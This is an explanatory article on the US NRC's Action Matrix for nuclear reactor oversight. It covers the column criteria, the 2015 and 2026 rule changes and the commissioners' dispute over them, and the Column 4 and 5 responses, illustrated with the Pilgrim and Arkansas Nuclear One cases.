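An input stays open until the licensee passes the supplemental inspection. If the inspectors are dissatisfied on any objective, they record their concerns and return for another inspection. After the licensee passes, the NRC issues the report and a letter announcing any change of column. The input then closes, effective from the date of the exit meeting.

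A plant must pass the inspection for the highest column it has reached. For example, a plant might pass a 95001 inspection for a White finding in the same quarter that a Yellow input begins. The White finding closes, but the plant moves to Column 3 and stays there until it passes a 95002 inspection.

Under the June 2021 edition of the manual, the NRC (2021) counted a finding for the quarter in which it started and the next three, however quickly the licensee fixed the problem. A region could keep the finding open longer if it justified doing so. In May 2023, the NRC (2023) removed this four-quarter period and made the inspection the only test for closing a finding, so a licensee could now leave early. An early edition of the manual had already kept inputs under consideration until the licensee met the inspection's requirements.

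A licensee that passes the inspection after five months can now return to Column 1 then, which gives it a reason to prepare promptly. The change also shortened the time in which a second or third White finding could overlap with the first, so plants that fixed their problems quickly became less likely to accumulate White inputs. The NRC stopped adding up White inputs three years later.

A further rule covers performance indicators because they can return to Green without any corrective action. Suppose a reactor's fourth unplanned scram turns its indicator White in the second quarter. In the third quarter, the oldest scram drops out of the four-quarter count and the indicator returns to Green before inspectors have checked why the reactor kept shutting down. The NRC then opens a parallel finding, an administrative entry with the indicator's old colour, dated 1 July. The plant stays in Column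 2 until it passes the supplemental inspection. In 2009, the NRC used parallel findings only when the supplemental inspection revealed a substantial inadequacy in the licensee's response.

A plant can also pass its inspection while the indicator is still White. The indicator then stops counting toward the plant's column, although the NRC's website continues to show it as White. If more scrams occur before the licensee's repairs have had time to work, the region can choose to wait. But if the indicator reaches Yellow, the plant moves to Column 3.

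### Inputs that count once or not at all

A single mistake can produce both a finding and a poor indicator. To avoid counting the mistake twice, the NRC removes the event behind the finding from the indicator's calculation and checks whether the indicator would still be above Green.

In the earlier example, the reactor had four unplanned scrams and a White indicator value of 3.5. Bad maintenance caused one of the scrams, and the NRC also graded that maintenance failure White. Without that scram, the value is 2.6, which is Green, so the plant has one White input. With five scrams, the value without the maintenance scram would be 3.5, which is still White, so both the finding and the indicator would count.

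When the rule leaves a choice of which inputs to exclude, the NRC uses the combination that puts the plant in the higher column. The rule does not apply between two indicators, so if one equipment failure pushes two indicators above Green, both count. Since May 2026, double counting has had less effect on a plant's column, because two White inputs lead to the same column as one. It can still determine whether a plant has one Yellow input or two, and so whether it is in Column 3 or Column 4.

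Old design issues do not count towards a column at all. These are errors in past engineering work, such as a wrong calculation from decades ago, that meet four conditions:

- The licensee found the error through a voluntary effort, such as reconstructing the plant's design records.
- It has corrected the error, or will do so within a reasonable time, and has taken steps to prevent a recurrence.
- Its routine checks were unlikely to have found the error earlier.
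- The error does not reflect a weakness in how the licensee works now.

A regional division director, after consulting headquarters, decides whether a finding qualifies as an old design issue. The NRC still grades and publishes the finding and inspects the licensee's response, using Inspection Procedure 95001 for a White finding and 95002 for a Yellow or Red one. But a plant with a Yellow old design issue and an unrelated Yellow indicator is in Column 3, not Column 4, because the two are not counted together.

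The treatment of old design issues is meant to encourage licensees to search for hidden faults before an accident exposes them, since they have less reason to look if each discovery makes their record worse. The 2026 exception for White findings applies similar reasoning to a much broader group of problems. It includes current failings, such as poor maintenance last month, whereas an old design issue must come from the past but can be any colour.

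### From two White inputs to three

For about the first 15 years of the process, a single Yellow input was enough to put a plant in Column 3. Two White inputs had the same effect if they fell in one cornerstone, as did three spread across a strategic performance area. When the NRC staff reviewed the two-White rule, they found no documented technical basis for it. Founding members of the process told them that an expert panel had considered a range of numbers and chosen conservatively. An earlier review, in 2003, had also found that the number came from "reasoned judgement", but found no data suggesting it was wrong.

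The pressure for change came partly from industry. At a public meeting in 2013, industry representatives said the cost of entering Column 3 was out of proportion to the risk of two White inputs. In a 2014 position paper, the Nuclear Energy Institute added that the low threshold gave licensees a reason to fight every preliminary White finding. An independent review of the process also recommended re-examining the criteria.

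The staff then asked how many White findings were as risky as one Yellow. They assumed that the average White finding raised core damage frequency by 5 × 10⁻⁶ per year:

Two findings: 2 × 5 × 10⁻⁶ = 1.0 × 10⁻⁵, exactly on the boundary with Yellow

Three findings: 3 × 5 × 10⁻⁶ = 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, just inside Yellow

The 21 White findings of 2011 to 2014 had a slightly lower average, 4.4 × 10⁻⁶. Two add up to 8.8 × 10⁻⁶, which is still White, and three to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, which is Yellow. Three White findings therefore seemed the better match for one Yellow. The calculation works only for averages, since two findings near the top of the White range add up to almost 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is Yellow. It also does not apply to security, radiation or emergency preparedness, where most grades do not come from a risk model.

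As a second test, the staff read old inspection reports. Since 2000, 31 plants had entered Column 3 on two White inputs alone, and the staff judged that only six of them would have entered it anyway. In most of the 95002 reports they reviewed on plants with only two White inputs, they found too little evidence of serious weaknesses in how the licensee ran the plant to support the Column 3 label. Most reports on plants with three White inputs or a Yellow did support it. At one plant with three White inputs, the inspectors put the combined risk in the Yellow range. At another, they recorded weaknesses in 11 components of safety culture, and the response included 145 action items. The staff acknowledged that these readings were subjective.

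The commissioners agreed to the change, and the NRC's *Change Notice 15-032* (2015) added it to the manual on 23 December 2015. After that, a cornerstone counted as degraded if it had three White inputs or one Yellow. Three White inputs spread across a strategic performance area still put a plant in Column 3. To compensate for the higher threshold, the staff planned to broaden procedure 95001 so that inspectors would look for common causes when a cornerstone had two White inputs.

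### One record under three sets of rules

To see the effect of these changes, suppose a plant receives four inputs within a year, the licensee identified none of the problems itself, and every input stays open. The 2000 column follows the original two-White rule, as the NRC's 2009 manual still defined it.

| New input | Column under the 2000 rules | Column under the 2015 rules | Column under the 2026 rules |
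|---|---|---|---|
| White in mitigating systems | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second White in mitigating systems | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| White in initiating events | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Yellow in initiating events | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Under the original rules, the second White input degrades the mitigating systems cornerstone and moves the plant to Column 3. The Yellow input then degrades a second cornerstone, and two degraded cornerstones put a plant in Column 4.

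Under the 2015 rules, two White inputs no longer degrade a cornerstone. The plant reaches Column 3 only with the third White input, which counts with the first two because the mitigating systems and initiating events cornerstones both belong to the reactor safety area. The Yellow input degrades only one cornerstone, so the plant stays in Column 3.

Under the 2026 rules, the White inputs never move the plant beyond Column 2, and the Yellow input alone puts it in Column 3. At the third input, the plant now faces a 95001 inspection instead of the 95002 inspection that either older set of rules would have required.

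### The dispute over ending accumulation

The staff proposed both 2026 changes in the paper Gavrilas sent to the commissioners in June 2025. They argued that the response to a problem should match its significance. They reasoned that each White input represents limited risk and should lead to its own limited response, just as Green findings do not add up to anything worse. Procedure 95001 already allowed more work when a plant had several White inputs. The staff also said that no plant had reached Column 3 through accumulated White inputs since 2015.

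The same paper listed the drawbacks of ending accumulation:

- A plant that would have qualified for a 95002 inspection would receive less oversight.
- If its problems continued, it might stay in Column 2 for longer than it should, which would delay closer scrutiny.
- The NRC would no longer determine independently whether safety culture had contributed to the problems.

To address the third drawback, the staff suggested a separate inspection of whether employees feel free to raise safety concerns. In May 2026, the NRC added guidance on this to procedure 95001 for cases where a safety culture issue comes to light. The guidance is a partial substitute because it covers only one aspect of safety culture and applies only after someone notices a problem.

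The staff also listed drawbacks of the exception for White findings that licensees identify. It could mask declining performance, lead to less inspection than before, make such findings seem less important, and cause arguments over who had found a problem. They added that licensees are already supposed to find and record their own problems, so an extra reward might be unnecessary. They expected clearer guidance to address most of these concerns.

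The comparison with Green findings is the weakest part of the staff's case. In 2015, the NRC staff said they did not add up Green findings because the Green range covers several orders of magnitude, which makes a count a poor measure of total risk. That reason applies less to White findings, whose range covers only a factor of ten. The staff also calculated that year that three average White findings add up to a Yellow level of risk, yet three White findings now bring a Column 2 response. The inspection reports the staff read at the time also supported a threshold of three more than they supported having none.

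The historical record is less clear than the staff suggested. Gavrilas wrote that very few plants had moved to higher columns because of multiple White findings since the process began, which is hard to reconcile with the 31 plants counted in 2015. No plant entered Column 3 through accumulated findings afterwards, but the NRC had just raised the threshold, and serious findings had become much rarer.

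In *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-25-0045*, Crowell concluded instead that if no plant had accumulated enough White findings since 2015, the programme might be working as intended and need no change. Crowell thought three White findings in one area suggested a decline that called for additional oversight, but approved the exception for White findings that licensees identify.

No plant triggered the rule in a decade. Licensees may have worked to avoid a third White finding because of the rule, or they may have had too few findings for it to matter. The lack of cases weakens the efficiency argument for removing the rule, because a rule that nobody triggers leads to no inspections. The NRC could still save time if licensees contest White findings less often now that the findings no longer accumulate, but the staff did not estimate that saving.

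*Commissioner Marzano's comments on SECY-25-0045* supported the aim of matching the response to significance but called the decision premature, mainly because of the order of the changes. Marzano argued that once the NRC stopped counting White findings that licensees had identified, fewer would count toward the existing threshold. That threshold might then become a good sign of degraded performance, because any three findings that still counted would be problems the licensee had missed. The staff were also about to propose new screening criteria for findings, and Marzano wanted to understand the combined effect first. The stricter "more than minor" screen followed in May 2026, four days after the new column criteria.

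Nieh (2025), in *Commissioner Nieh's comments on SECY-25-0045*, approved the change and argued that the process "was not designed to be a predictive program". Nieh trusted resident inspectors to notice a decline and raise it with the plant's managers, and saw the regular inspections of how licensees fix problems as a further safeguard. On this view, the matrix does not need to treat several small problems as a warning of a larger one. The objection is that a resident inspector's concern alone does not move a plant to Column 3.

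Wright, the chairman when voting began, also approved all the changes to the assessment programme. The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2026) shows that Commissioner Weaver approved the paper too, so the proposal to end accumulation passed three to two. All five commissioners supported the exception for White findings that licensees identify. The Commission issued its decision memorandum on 26 January 2026 and told the staff to define such findings clearly.

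### Deviations from the matrix

The staff also responded to the concern about plants with many White inputs by saying that the NRC could deviate from the matrix and give such a plant more oversight. A deviation can make the prescribed response stronger or weaker. Under the manual, deviations are only for rare cases, such as an unusual type of finding that the grading procedure was not designed to handle and that would otherwise lead to the wrong level of attention.

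The regional office requests the deviation in a memorandum that describes the plant's problems, the response the matrix requires, the alternative the region proposes and the reasons for it. The regional administrator sends the memorandum to the director of the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, who must concur. The executive director for operations, the agency's most senior staff official, then decides whether to approve the deviation and informs the commissioners. The NRC sends the licensee the signed memorandum and publishes it, except for any sensitive security information.

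Only the inputs determine a plant's column, so a deviation never changes it. A plant with five White inputs could receive a 95002 inspection through a deviation, but it would still be in Column 2. The column remains a record of how the plant performed, and the deviation is a separate, public decision about how to respond. If managers could move a plant because they disliked the result, the columns would depend on their judgement, as the old watch list did.

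The 2026 change made the larger inspection discretionary for a plant with three White inputs in one area. Under the 2015 rules, such a plant got the larger inspection unless officials approved a deviation to prevent it. It now gets the smaller inspection unless a region asks for more and two senior officials agree. Regions may hesitate to ask because the commissioners have wanted few deviations since 2000.

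A region does not need this approval to widen a supplemental inspection when the licensee is not doing what its column requires, or to exclude an old design issue under a separate procedure. After each deviation, headquarters and the region must work out why the prescribed response did not fit and whether to change the rules.

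## Column 4: multiple or repetitive degraded cornerstones

A plant enters Column 4 when it has two or more Yellow inputs open at once, or one Red. The regional office runs the response in Columns 2 and 3, but in Column 4 the agency's most senior staff and the commissioners become involved, and the NRC should keep a shutdown order under consideration, among other actions.

### Entry criteria before and after May 2026

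Until May 2026, a plant could also reach Column 4 by having several degraded cornerstones at once, or by having a "repetitive degraded cornerstone", meaning one that had stayed degraded for too long. In a late-2000s edition of the manual, the NRC set the limit at five or more quarters in a row with two White inputs or one Yellow. At least one finding also had to be in its first four quarters, so the rule applied to plants that added a new problem before they had fixed an old one.

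By May 2023, the NRC had narrowed the definition of a repetitive degraded cornerstone. The cornerstone had to be degraded for more than five quarters, and the plant needed either four White inputs at once or a Yellow and a White. The table compares those criteria with the current ones for a plant whose licensee identified none of the problems itself.

| Inputs open together | Column, May 2023 criteria | Column, May 2026 criteria |
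|---|---|---|
| One Red | 4 | 4 |
| Two Yellow | 4 | 4 |
| One Yellow in one cornerstone, three White in another | 4 | 3 |
| One Yellow and one White, for six quarters | 4 | 3 |
| Three White in each of two cornerstones | 4 | 2 |

A plant no longer moves to a higher column because a problem has stayed open too long, so a licensee that cannot fix a Yellow problem stays in Column 3. The staff's principle that the response should match a problem's significance is harder to defend here, because a problem of any colour that stays open for six quarters is evidence about the licensee's ability to fix things.

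Some wording from the old rule remains. The NRC still calls Column 4 the "Multiple/Repetitive Degraded Cornerstone Column". In its instructions for the quarterly review, it still tells regions to send a letter announcing Column 4 actions when a plant with a repetitive degraded cornerstone enters its sixth quarter. But a repetitive degraded cornerstone is not among the entry criteria, and the 2026 edition no longer defines the term. The leftover wording is probably an editing oversight, since the NRC stated in its change notice that it had revised the criteria for Column 4. Until the NRC corrects the text, a plant that has had one Yellow input for six quarters stays in Column 3 under the entry criteria but appears to move to Column 4 under the quarterly review instructions.

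### Inspection 95003

The supplemental inspection for Column 4 follows the NRC's procedure 95003, *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 4 (Multiple/Repetitive Degraded Cornerstone) Inputs* (2022). This edition was still in force in August 2026, according to the NRC inspection manual's *Table of Contents* (2026). The NRC budgets 3,000 hours for one such inspection a year, about 15 times its 2015 estimate for a Column 3 inspection.

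The NRC first has to decide whether the plant can keep running during the rest of the agency's response. It normally sends inspectors promptly for an interim inspection, and they also consider whether the agency should act at once to stop the decline. The NRC can skip this step if it can already answer the question from recent inspections, or if the licensee has been unusually quick to find and correct the causes. A plant that enters Column 4 suddenly, through a single Red finding, is more likely to need an interim inspection than one that declined gradually, because inspectors already know the second plant's problems.

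For the full inspection, the NRC draws most of the team from headquarters and other regions to bring in people who have not been overseeing the plant. The team includes a senior reactor analyst and specialists in safety culture. It examines every strategic performance area in which the plant has an input above Green. In reactor safety, for example, inspectors choose one or more important systems and check whether the equipment as built can do its job. They also check how workers maintain and test it, whether the procedures are technically sound, and whether past repairs worked. They review the licensee's account of what went wrong and independently assess how far the problems extend.

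The analyst may also assess the combined risk of several findings if they overlapped in time. The matrix no longer adds up White inputs in this way, so analysts assess combined risk only after a plant has reached Column 4 for another reason.

When the whole team works together, it typically spends two weeks at the plant, one or two weeks away and a final week back on site. A public meeting follows about three weeks later. The team leader can also split the work into smaller inspections, each on a different subject. One group might visit during a maintenance shutdown, when it can watch work that does not happen at other times. Splitting the work can answer the most urgent questions early, but it can also spread the inspection over many months.

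The team must also examine the NRC's own performance. It compares what it found with the plant's earlier findings and indicators to judge whether the Reactor Oversight Process responded properly to the decline. This is the agency's most direct test of whether the matrix gave enough warning, but the team presents the results in a separate report that the NRC does not publish.

### Safety culture and the improvement plan

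The licensee is expected to identify the individual and collective causes of its problems, write a performance improvement plan, and commission a third-party safety culture assessment. The assessors cannot belong to the licensee's organisation or operate the plant. In Column 3, if the NRC asks for an assessment, staff from the company's other plants may do it.

NRC specialists then check the outside assessors' qualifications, their methods and whether their conclusions follow from their data. The specialists also do their own assessment, scaled to their confidence in the outside one. If the outside work was sound, they may interview only groups of workers where it found problems. If it was poor, they may assess the whole site independently. They use interviews, focus groups and observation, but do not run surveys.

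The culture review is one of the largest parts of the inspection, taking an estimated 200 to 520 hours. It is also hard to finish on schedule because some changes in a workforce's attitudes can take several years, so inspectors may have to return to judge whether the licensee's measures have worked.

### The action letter and the quarterly decision

After the inspection, the executive director for operations decides, with the regional administrator and the director of the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, whether the NRC should do more. At a minimum, the region issues a confirmatory action letter, which records the licensee's commitments. The letter must identify the actions that will justify moving the plant out of Column 4 once the NRC confirms they worked. The NRC wants these terms to be as clear and objective as possible.

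The agency can also demand information from the licensee, carry out more inspections or issue an order, up to and including a shutdown order. It can take these steps before inspection 95003 is finished. The region should consider each of them when significant new information about the plant appears, but none is required.

The commissioners expect to question the licensee's managers within six months of the plant entering Column 4, although they can set a later date. Every quarter, the NRC must also consider whether to move the plant to Column 5, transfer it to the IMC 0350 process for troubled plants that are shut down, or take other regulatory action. It must record the decision in a letter or an inspection report.

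| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Inspection 95003 | Mandatory unless the NRC approves a deviation |
| Prompt interim inspection | Normal, but the NRC can waive it |
| Splitting the inspection into parts | Optional |
| Third-party safety culture assessment | Expected of the licensee |
| NRC safety culture assessment | Mandatory unless the NRC approves a deviation, but staff may rely on the third party's results after validating them |
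| Performance improvement plan | Expected of the licensee |
| Confirmatory action letter | Mandatory |
| Meeting with the commissioners | Expected within six months, but they may delay it |
| Quarterly consideration of Column 5, the IMC 0350 process or other action | Mandatory to consider and record |
| Demand for information, order or shutdown | Optional |

The mandatory steps produce a thorough diagnosis and a written set of commitments, but they do not require the reactor to stop. A plant can generate power for years in Column 4 as long as the NRC keeps concluding that it is safe to run.

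### Leaving Column 4

A plant stays in Column 4 until NRC inspectors confirm that the licensee has met the terms of the action letter, even if the plant passes supplemental inspection 95003 and its findings close. It can therefore be in Column 4 with no open inputs, which the NRC notes on its public website.

The NRC adopted this rule because real improvement at such a plant typically takes longer than several quarters. Before releasing a plant, the NRC's regional offices look for signs of lasting improvement, such as an absence of new events that reveal the same weaknesses and inspections that show progress in the worst areas. In the late 2000s, the NRC achieved a similar delay by holding the original findings open beyond their normal four quarters.

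Once the NRC closes the letter, the plant moves to the column its remaining inputs require, or straight to Column 1 if it has none. For up to two years after the original findings close, the region may still use some Column 3 or 4 measures without approving a deviation. Senior NRC managers can attend progress meetings, and inspectors can spend up to 200 more hours on follow-up. The late-2000s edition allowed only one year of this extra oversight.

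The NRC fixed the criteria for entering Column 4 in advance for every plant, but it writes the exit terms for each plant separately, after the inspection and largely from the licensee's own improvement plan. This lets the terms fit the plant's actual problems, but a licensee entering Column 4 cannot know what it will have to do to leave.

### Palo Verde, Browns Ferry and Arkansas Nuclear One

Few reactors have been through this process. *The NRC's Reactor Oversight Process*, a 2011 paper by the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), calculated that an average of two out of about 100 reactors were in Column 4 in any quarter of the oversight program's first decade. None were in Column 5.

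The NRC's critics cite Palo Verde 3 in Arizona, which was in Column 4 in 2007, as a success for the oversight process. When the plant's results first worsened, its owner, the Arizona Public Service Company, blamed isolated events and statistical anomalies. The extra inspections that came with Column 2 then found more events of the kind the company had called isolated. As the plant fell through Columns 3 and 4, the owner replaced its senior managers with a team that worked on improving performance instead of defending it. UCS credited the process with producing repeated warnings until the owner acted.

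The praise carries some weight because it comes from an organisation that was otherwise critical of the process. But the owner did not change course after the first warnings, and Unit 3 spent 18 of the decade's 40 quarters outside Column 1. The case also cannot show how much of the recovery was due to NRC pressure and how much to the new managers.

Browns Ferry 1 in Alabama entered Column 4 because of one Red finding. A plant that enters this way can have a good record until the serious problem comes to light, so inspectors have to find out quickly whether the problem is isolated. The NRC revised procedure 95003 in January 2002 to reflect lessons from inspections at Indian Point 2 in New York, and again in December 2015 to include good practices from the inspection that followed the Browns Ferry finding. The 2015 revision also clarified when the Column 4 inspection should happen. An independent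 review had recommended this so that the NRC would decide promptly whether a plant could keep operating.

By 2 August 2017, Browns Ferry 1 had left Column 4. The NRC's *Action Matrix* for that date lists all three Browns Ferry reactors in Column 2 because of a security finding from that spring.

The same listing has three reactors in Column 4: Pilgrim in Massachusetts and both units of Arkansas Nuclear One. Each Arkansas unit had a Yellow finding in initiating events from the first quarter of 2014 and another in mitigating systems from the third quarter, and these two findings alone were enough to place it in Column 4. Each also had a security finding above Green, whose exact colour the NRC does not publish. Unit 2 received a further White finding in late 2016, which did not change its column.

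Because a finding counts from the first day of its quarter, the Arkansas units met the criteria for Column 4 from 1 July 2014. They were still in the column more than three years later. Power Magazine's *Pilgrim's Woes Continue as NRC Increases Oversight* (2015) noted that the only plants in the column in September 2015 were Arkansas Nuclear One and Pilgrim, both owned by Entergy. Trouble at one Entergy plant could not move another to a higher column.

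### Pilgrim, 2015 to 2019

Pilgrim declined gradually. Its performance indicators for initiating events turned White in the third and fourth quarters of 2013, after a series of unplanned shutdowns. Under the rules at the time, two White inputs degraded the cornerstone.

In January 2015, two power lines failed in a blizzard and forced the plant to shut down. Several hours later, plant staff reported that a system for injecting cooling water at high pressure had also failed. The NRC's next White finding concerned the safety relief valves, which release excess pressure from the reactor. One valve had malfunctioned after a shutdown in February 2013. According to the NRC, Entergy could have prevented the 2015 problem by finding and correcting the cause then.

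This third input came in the sixth quarter in which the initiating events cornerstone was degraded. The NRC made the White grade final on 1 September 2015 and moved Pilgrim to Column 4 for a repetitive degraded cornerstone. Less than two weeks earlier, it had completed an inspection in which it rated Entergy's programme for finding and fixing problems at the plant as marginal. In response to the move, Massachusetts governor Charlie Baker wrote to Entergy demanding a proper analysis of the shutdowns, as Power Magazine reported, and Senator Edward Markey urged the NRC to maintain aggressive oversight.

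The dates below come mainly from the NRC's *Pilgrim, Column 4 Activities, Inspections, and Other Milestones* (2019).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2015 | Final White finding and entry into Column 4 |
| January 2016 | Phase A of inspection 95003 (report on 29 February) |
| April 2016 | Phase B (report on 18 May) |
| November 2016 to January 2017 | Phase C, with three weeks on site (report on 10 May 2017) |
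| 2 August 2017 | Confirmatory action letter |
| February 2018 to January 2019 | Reports on five follow-up inspections |
| 4 March 2019 | NRC closes the letter |

The NRC focused the inspection on corrective action and safety culture because Pilgrim had been persistently weak at fixing problems. Faults such as losses of outside power and relief valve failures had recurred more than once, according to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Increased Oversight at Pilgrim Nuclear Power Plant*. In the Phase C report, the NRC recorded ten violations and other findings, plus one that it provisionally graded above Green.

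The first phase of the inspection began more than four months after Pilgrim entered Column 4, and the action letter came 23 months after entry. ExchangeMonitor reported that Entergy announced, a month after the plant entered the column, that it would close Pilgrim because of market conditions. The company still had to complete the recovery programme to leave Column 4.

Throughout this time, the NRC repeatedly decided not to move Pilgrim beyond Column 4. After Phase B, an agency spokesman said that the plant was operating safely and that no further action was needed for now, according to ExchangeMonitor (2016). In a letter quoted in ExchangeMonitor's *Pilgrim to Remain in NRC Column 4* (2017), the regional administrator told Entergy in early 2017 that the plant was still safe to run, but that the agency would keep assessing whether to move it to Column 5 and order a shutdown. In August 2018,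 the regional administrator again concluded that the plant was safe to run.

When the NRC (2017) issued the action letter, it said that Entergy would substantially address Pilgrim's problems if it carried out the listed actions effectively, and promised to check progress every quarter. In September 2018, a team visited to review those commitments, closed 45 actions, and noted a marked improvement in safety culture since early 2017 (NRC, *Pilgrim Nuclear Power Station*, 2018).

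In March 2019, after three and a half years in Column 4, Pilgrim moved directly to Column 1. Entergy's *Pilgrim Nuclear Power Station Returned to Normal Regulatory Oversight* reported thousands of hours of extra reviews and inspections over the previous two years.

### Pilgrim under the 2026 criteria

Under the 2026 criteria, Pilgrim's three White inputs would put it in Column 2. The criteria that the NRC adopted in December 2015, less than four months after Pilgrim entered Column 4, would have put it in Column 3 because all three inputs were in the reactor safety area.

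| Reactor | Inputs | Actual column | December 2015 criteria | May 2026 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim | Two White in initiating events, one White in mitigating systems | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Arkansas Nuclear One 1 | Two Yellow, one security finding above Green | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Browns Ferry 1 | One Red | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The result for Pilgrim depends on four assumptions:

- NRC staff would still give the three inputs the same colour. The newer "more than minor" screen would probably not remove the valve finding, since it concerned equipment that had actually failed.
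- The valve finding would not count as licensee-identified. If it did, the two White indicators would still hold the plant in Column 2 until Entergy passed the inspection for them.
- The provisional finding from Phase C would not become an input. It was not among Pilgrim's inputs in August 2017. A fourth White would make no difference, but a Yellow would put the plant in Column 3 and a Red in Column 4.
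- The NRC would not approve a deviation to give Pilgrim more oversight.

In Column 2, Entergy would have had to analyse the two initiating events inputs together and pass a 95001 inspection of about 40 hours. Column 2 would not have required a third-party safety culture assessment, an action letter or a meeting with the commissioners. Supporters of the 2026 criteria could reply that Pilgrim never had an input above White and that the NRC repeatedly found it safe to run, so a Column 4 response was out of proportion to the risk.

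The case for the larger response is based on the pattern behind the inputs. Entergy had left a faulty valve uncorrected for nearly two years, and inspectors had rated its repair programme as marginal. That rating was not an Action Matrix input in 2015 and is not one now. Under the old criteria, the length of time the cornerstone had been degraded served as a proxy for it and moved the plant to Column 4 automatically. Today, a region that saw the same pattern would have to request a deviation to get the same inspection.

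## Column 5 and the order to shut down

A plant enters Column 2, 3 or 4 when its open inputs reach a stated colour and number. Column 5, the strongest response in the Action Matrix, has no such threshold. The NRC places a plant there when it judges the licensee's performance unacceptable, and the reactor may not run while the plant is there.

### The test and its three example grounds

Performance is unacceptable when the NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the licensee can or will run the plant in a way that protects public health and safety. For example, the licensee might no longer know whether its equipment matches the approved design, or it might repeatedly fail to fix known problems.

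In the lower columns, the NRC presumes that a plant is safe to run. According to the NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), baseline inspections and performance indicators are enough to provide reasonable assurance of safety at a plant that performs well in the seven cornerstones. To use Column 5, the agency only has to conclude that it no longer has that assurance, not prove that an accident is likely.

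In the manual chapter that contains the matrix, the NRC gives three examples of unacceptable performance:

- **Violations:** The licensee has committed multiple escalated violations of its licence, its technical specifications (the operating limits attached to the licence), regulations or orders. Escalated violations are the more serious ones, including those that accompany a finding above Green.
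- **Design:** The NRC has lost confidence that the licensee can maintain and operate the plant within its design basis, the conditions and limits that the plant's safety case assumes. The evidence might be several significant cases in which the plant was outside those limits because of unsuitable modifications, missing design records, poor control of changes or an ineffective programme for fixing problems.
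- **Management:** The licensee's management controls have repeatedly failed to deal with significant concerns and stop them from recurring.

The NRC sets no numerical threshold for any of these grounds. It does not define how many violations are "multiple" or how many failures make a pattern, and it can find performance unacceptable on other grounds. It expects a plant to enter Column 4 and go through inspection 95003 before being considered for Column 5, but does not require this, so a plant could go directly from Column 1 to Column 5 if a serious enough problem came to light.

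In its answers to questions about Pilgrim, the Massachusetts plant that left Column 4 in March 2019, the NRC explained how it had applied the three grounds. It wrote that Pilgrim had no further escalated violations while in Column 4, and that the 95003 inspection produced only one finding that might have been above Green. Inspectors had not found multiple significant cases of the plant being outside its design basis, and the agency saw no pattern of management failing to prevent significant problems from recurring.

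The last of these conclusions is the hardest to check. A repeated relief valve failure had helped put Pilgrim in Column 4, and the same page describes some of the plant's other problems as repetitive. The NRC could reasonably decide that this was not a pattern, but without a stated number of repeats that counts as one, nobody outside the agency could have predicted the decision or shown it was wrong.

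### From the judgement to the order

In Column 5, the NRC must issue a shutdown order if it judges a licensee's performance unacceptable. In Column 4, an order is only one of several options. The NRC's only discretion in Column 5 is therefore in deciding whether performance is unacceptable, and officials who want to avoid issuing an order have to avoid reaching that conclusion.

The Column 5 criteria assign this judgement to the NRC as a whole and do not name an official. For a plant already in Column 4, the executive director for operations and two other senior managers decide whether an order is warranted. The commissioners have ultimate legal authority and can issue an order themselves.

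Legally, the order modifies, suspends or revokes the plant's licence. The NRC can make it effective immediately if public safety requires it or the licensee broke the rules wilfully. The licensee can request a hearing, but normally has to obey the order in the meantime.

The licensee must then satisfy the NRC that it is fit to run the plant again. The NRC expects it to commission a third-party safety culture assessment, which the NRC checks or supplements with its own. The licensee's senior managers meet the executive director or a designee, and then the commissioners, to discuss what must happen before the plant can restart. The NRC sets the detailed conditions through the IMC 0350 process, its separate oversight of plants shut down with significant performance or operational problems.

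### Plants A to E

A plant can be shut down without being in Column 5, and it can be in the IMC 0350 process without an order. The NRC distinguishes these cases in its manual using five hypothetical plants that have all already entered Column 4.

| Plant | What happens to the reactor | NRC's judgement | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | It keeps running | Performance is poor but not unacceptable | Column 4 |
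| B | The licensee shuts it down voluntarily | Performance is poor but not unacceptable | Column 4 |
| C | The licensee shuts it down voluntarily | Performance is poor but not unacceptable, and managers decide that the plant needs the separate process | IMC 0350 |
| D | The licensee shuts it down voluntarily, and the NRC then issues a shutdown order | Performance is unacceptable | Column 5, under IMC 0350 |
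| E | It is running when the NRC orders it to shut down | Performance is unacceptable | Column 5, under IMC 0350 |

Plants A and B each receive a 95003 inspection and a confirmatory action letter recording the plant's commitments. Plant B's voluntary shutdown does not change its column. Plant C also shuts down voluntarily and receives a letter, but it meets the entry conditions for the IMC 0350 process, and NRC managers choose to use that process.

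Plant D's reactor is already off, so the order affects its restart. A licensee that shuts down voluntarily, without committing to wait for the NRC, could restart on its own, but after an order it needs the agency's permission. Plant E is the only one of the five plants that the NRC forces to stop generating power.

### The IMC 0350 process

The current rules are in the NRC's *Oversight of Reactor Facilities in a Shutdown Condition* (2023), which was still in force on 28 August 2026, according to the NRC's list of manual chapters. A plant normally has to meet four conditions to enter the process:

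- It is in Column 4 or 5, or it has had a significant operational event, meaning one that poses an actual or potential hazard to the public, property or the environment.
- It is shut down, or the licensee has committed to shut it down, to deal with the problems.
- A confirmatory action letter or an order is keeping it shut.
- The regional administrator decides to use the process, and the director of the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation agrees.

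The process is automatic for a plant in Column 5. In other cases, the regional administrator considers how thoroughly the licensee has investigated its problems, how much it still has to discover and how long the shutdown will probably last. A licensee that understands what went wrong and has a suitable plan may stay under normal oversight, like Plant B, while one still uncovering problems is more likely to be treated like Plant C.

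The May 2026 changes to the matrix probably narrowed this route, although the NRC did not revise IMC 0350. Fewer combinations of inputs now lead to Column 4, so fewer plants can qualify through poor performance alone. Plants that no longer reach Column 4 also miss the quarterly review that Column 4 plants receive.

Once a plant enters the process, the regional administrator appoints an oversight panel. A senior manager from the region usually chairs it, with a vice chair from headquarters. The other members include branch chiefs, the plant's project manager at headquarters and its senior resident inspector. To make a decision, the panel typically needs its chair or vice chair and at least three other members, one of them from headquarters.

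The panel reviews the plant's last four quarters of operation and writes a restart checklist, which the regional administrator approves. The checklist covers the causes of the shutdown, the repairs and the safety culture assessment. The panel's chair can add problems that inspectors find later, and any problem that the NRC grades White, Yellow or Red is serious enough to be considered for the checklist. The licensee can leave some issues until after restart if the panel records why, and inspectors need to complete only the supplemental inspections that bear directly on the restart before it happens.

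The NRC also watches the licensee's other plants, because a company that spends heavily on one troubled reactor may cut spending on the rest. NRC inspectors at those sites look for equipment that is becoming less reliable.

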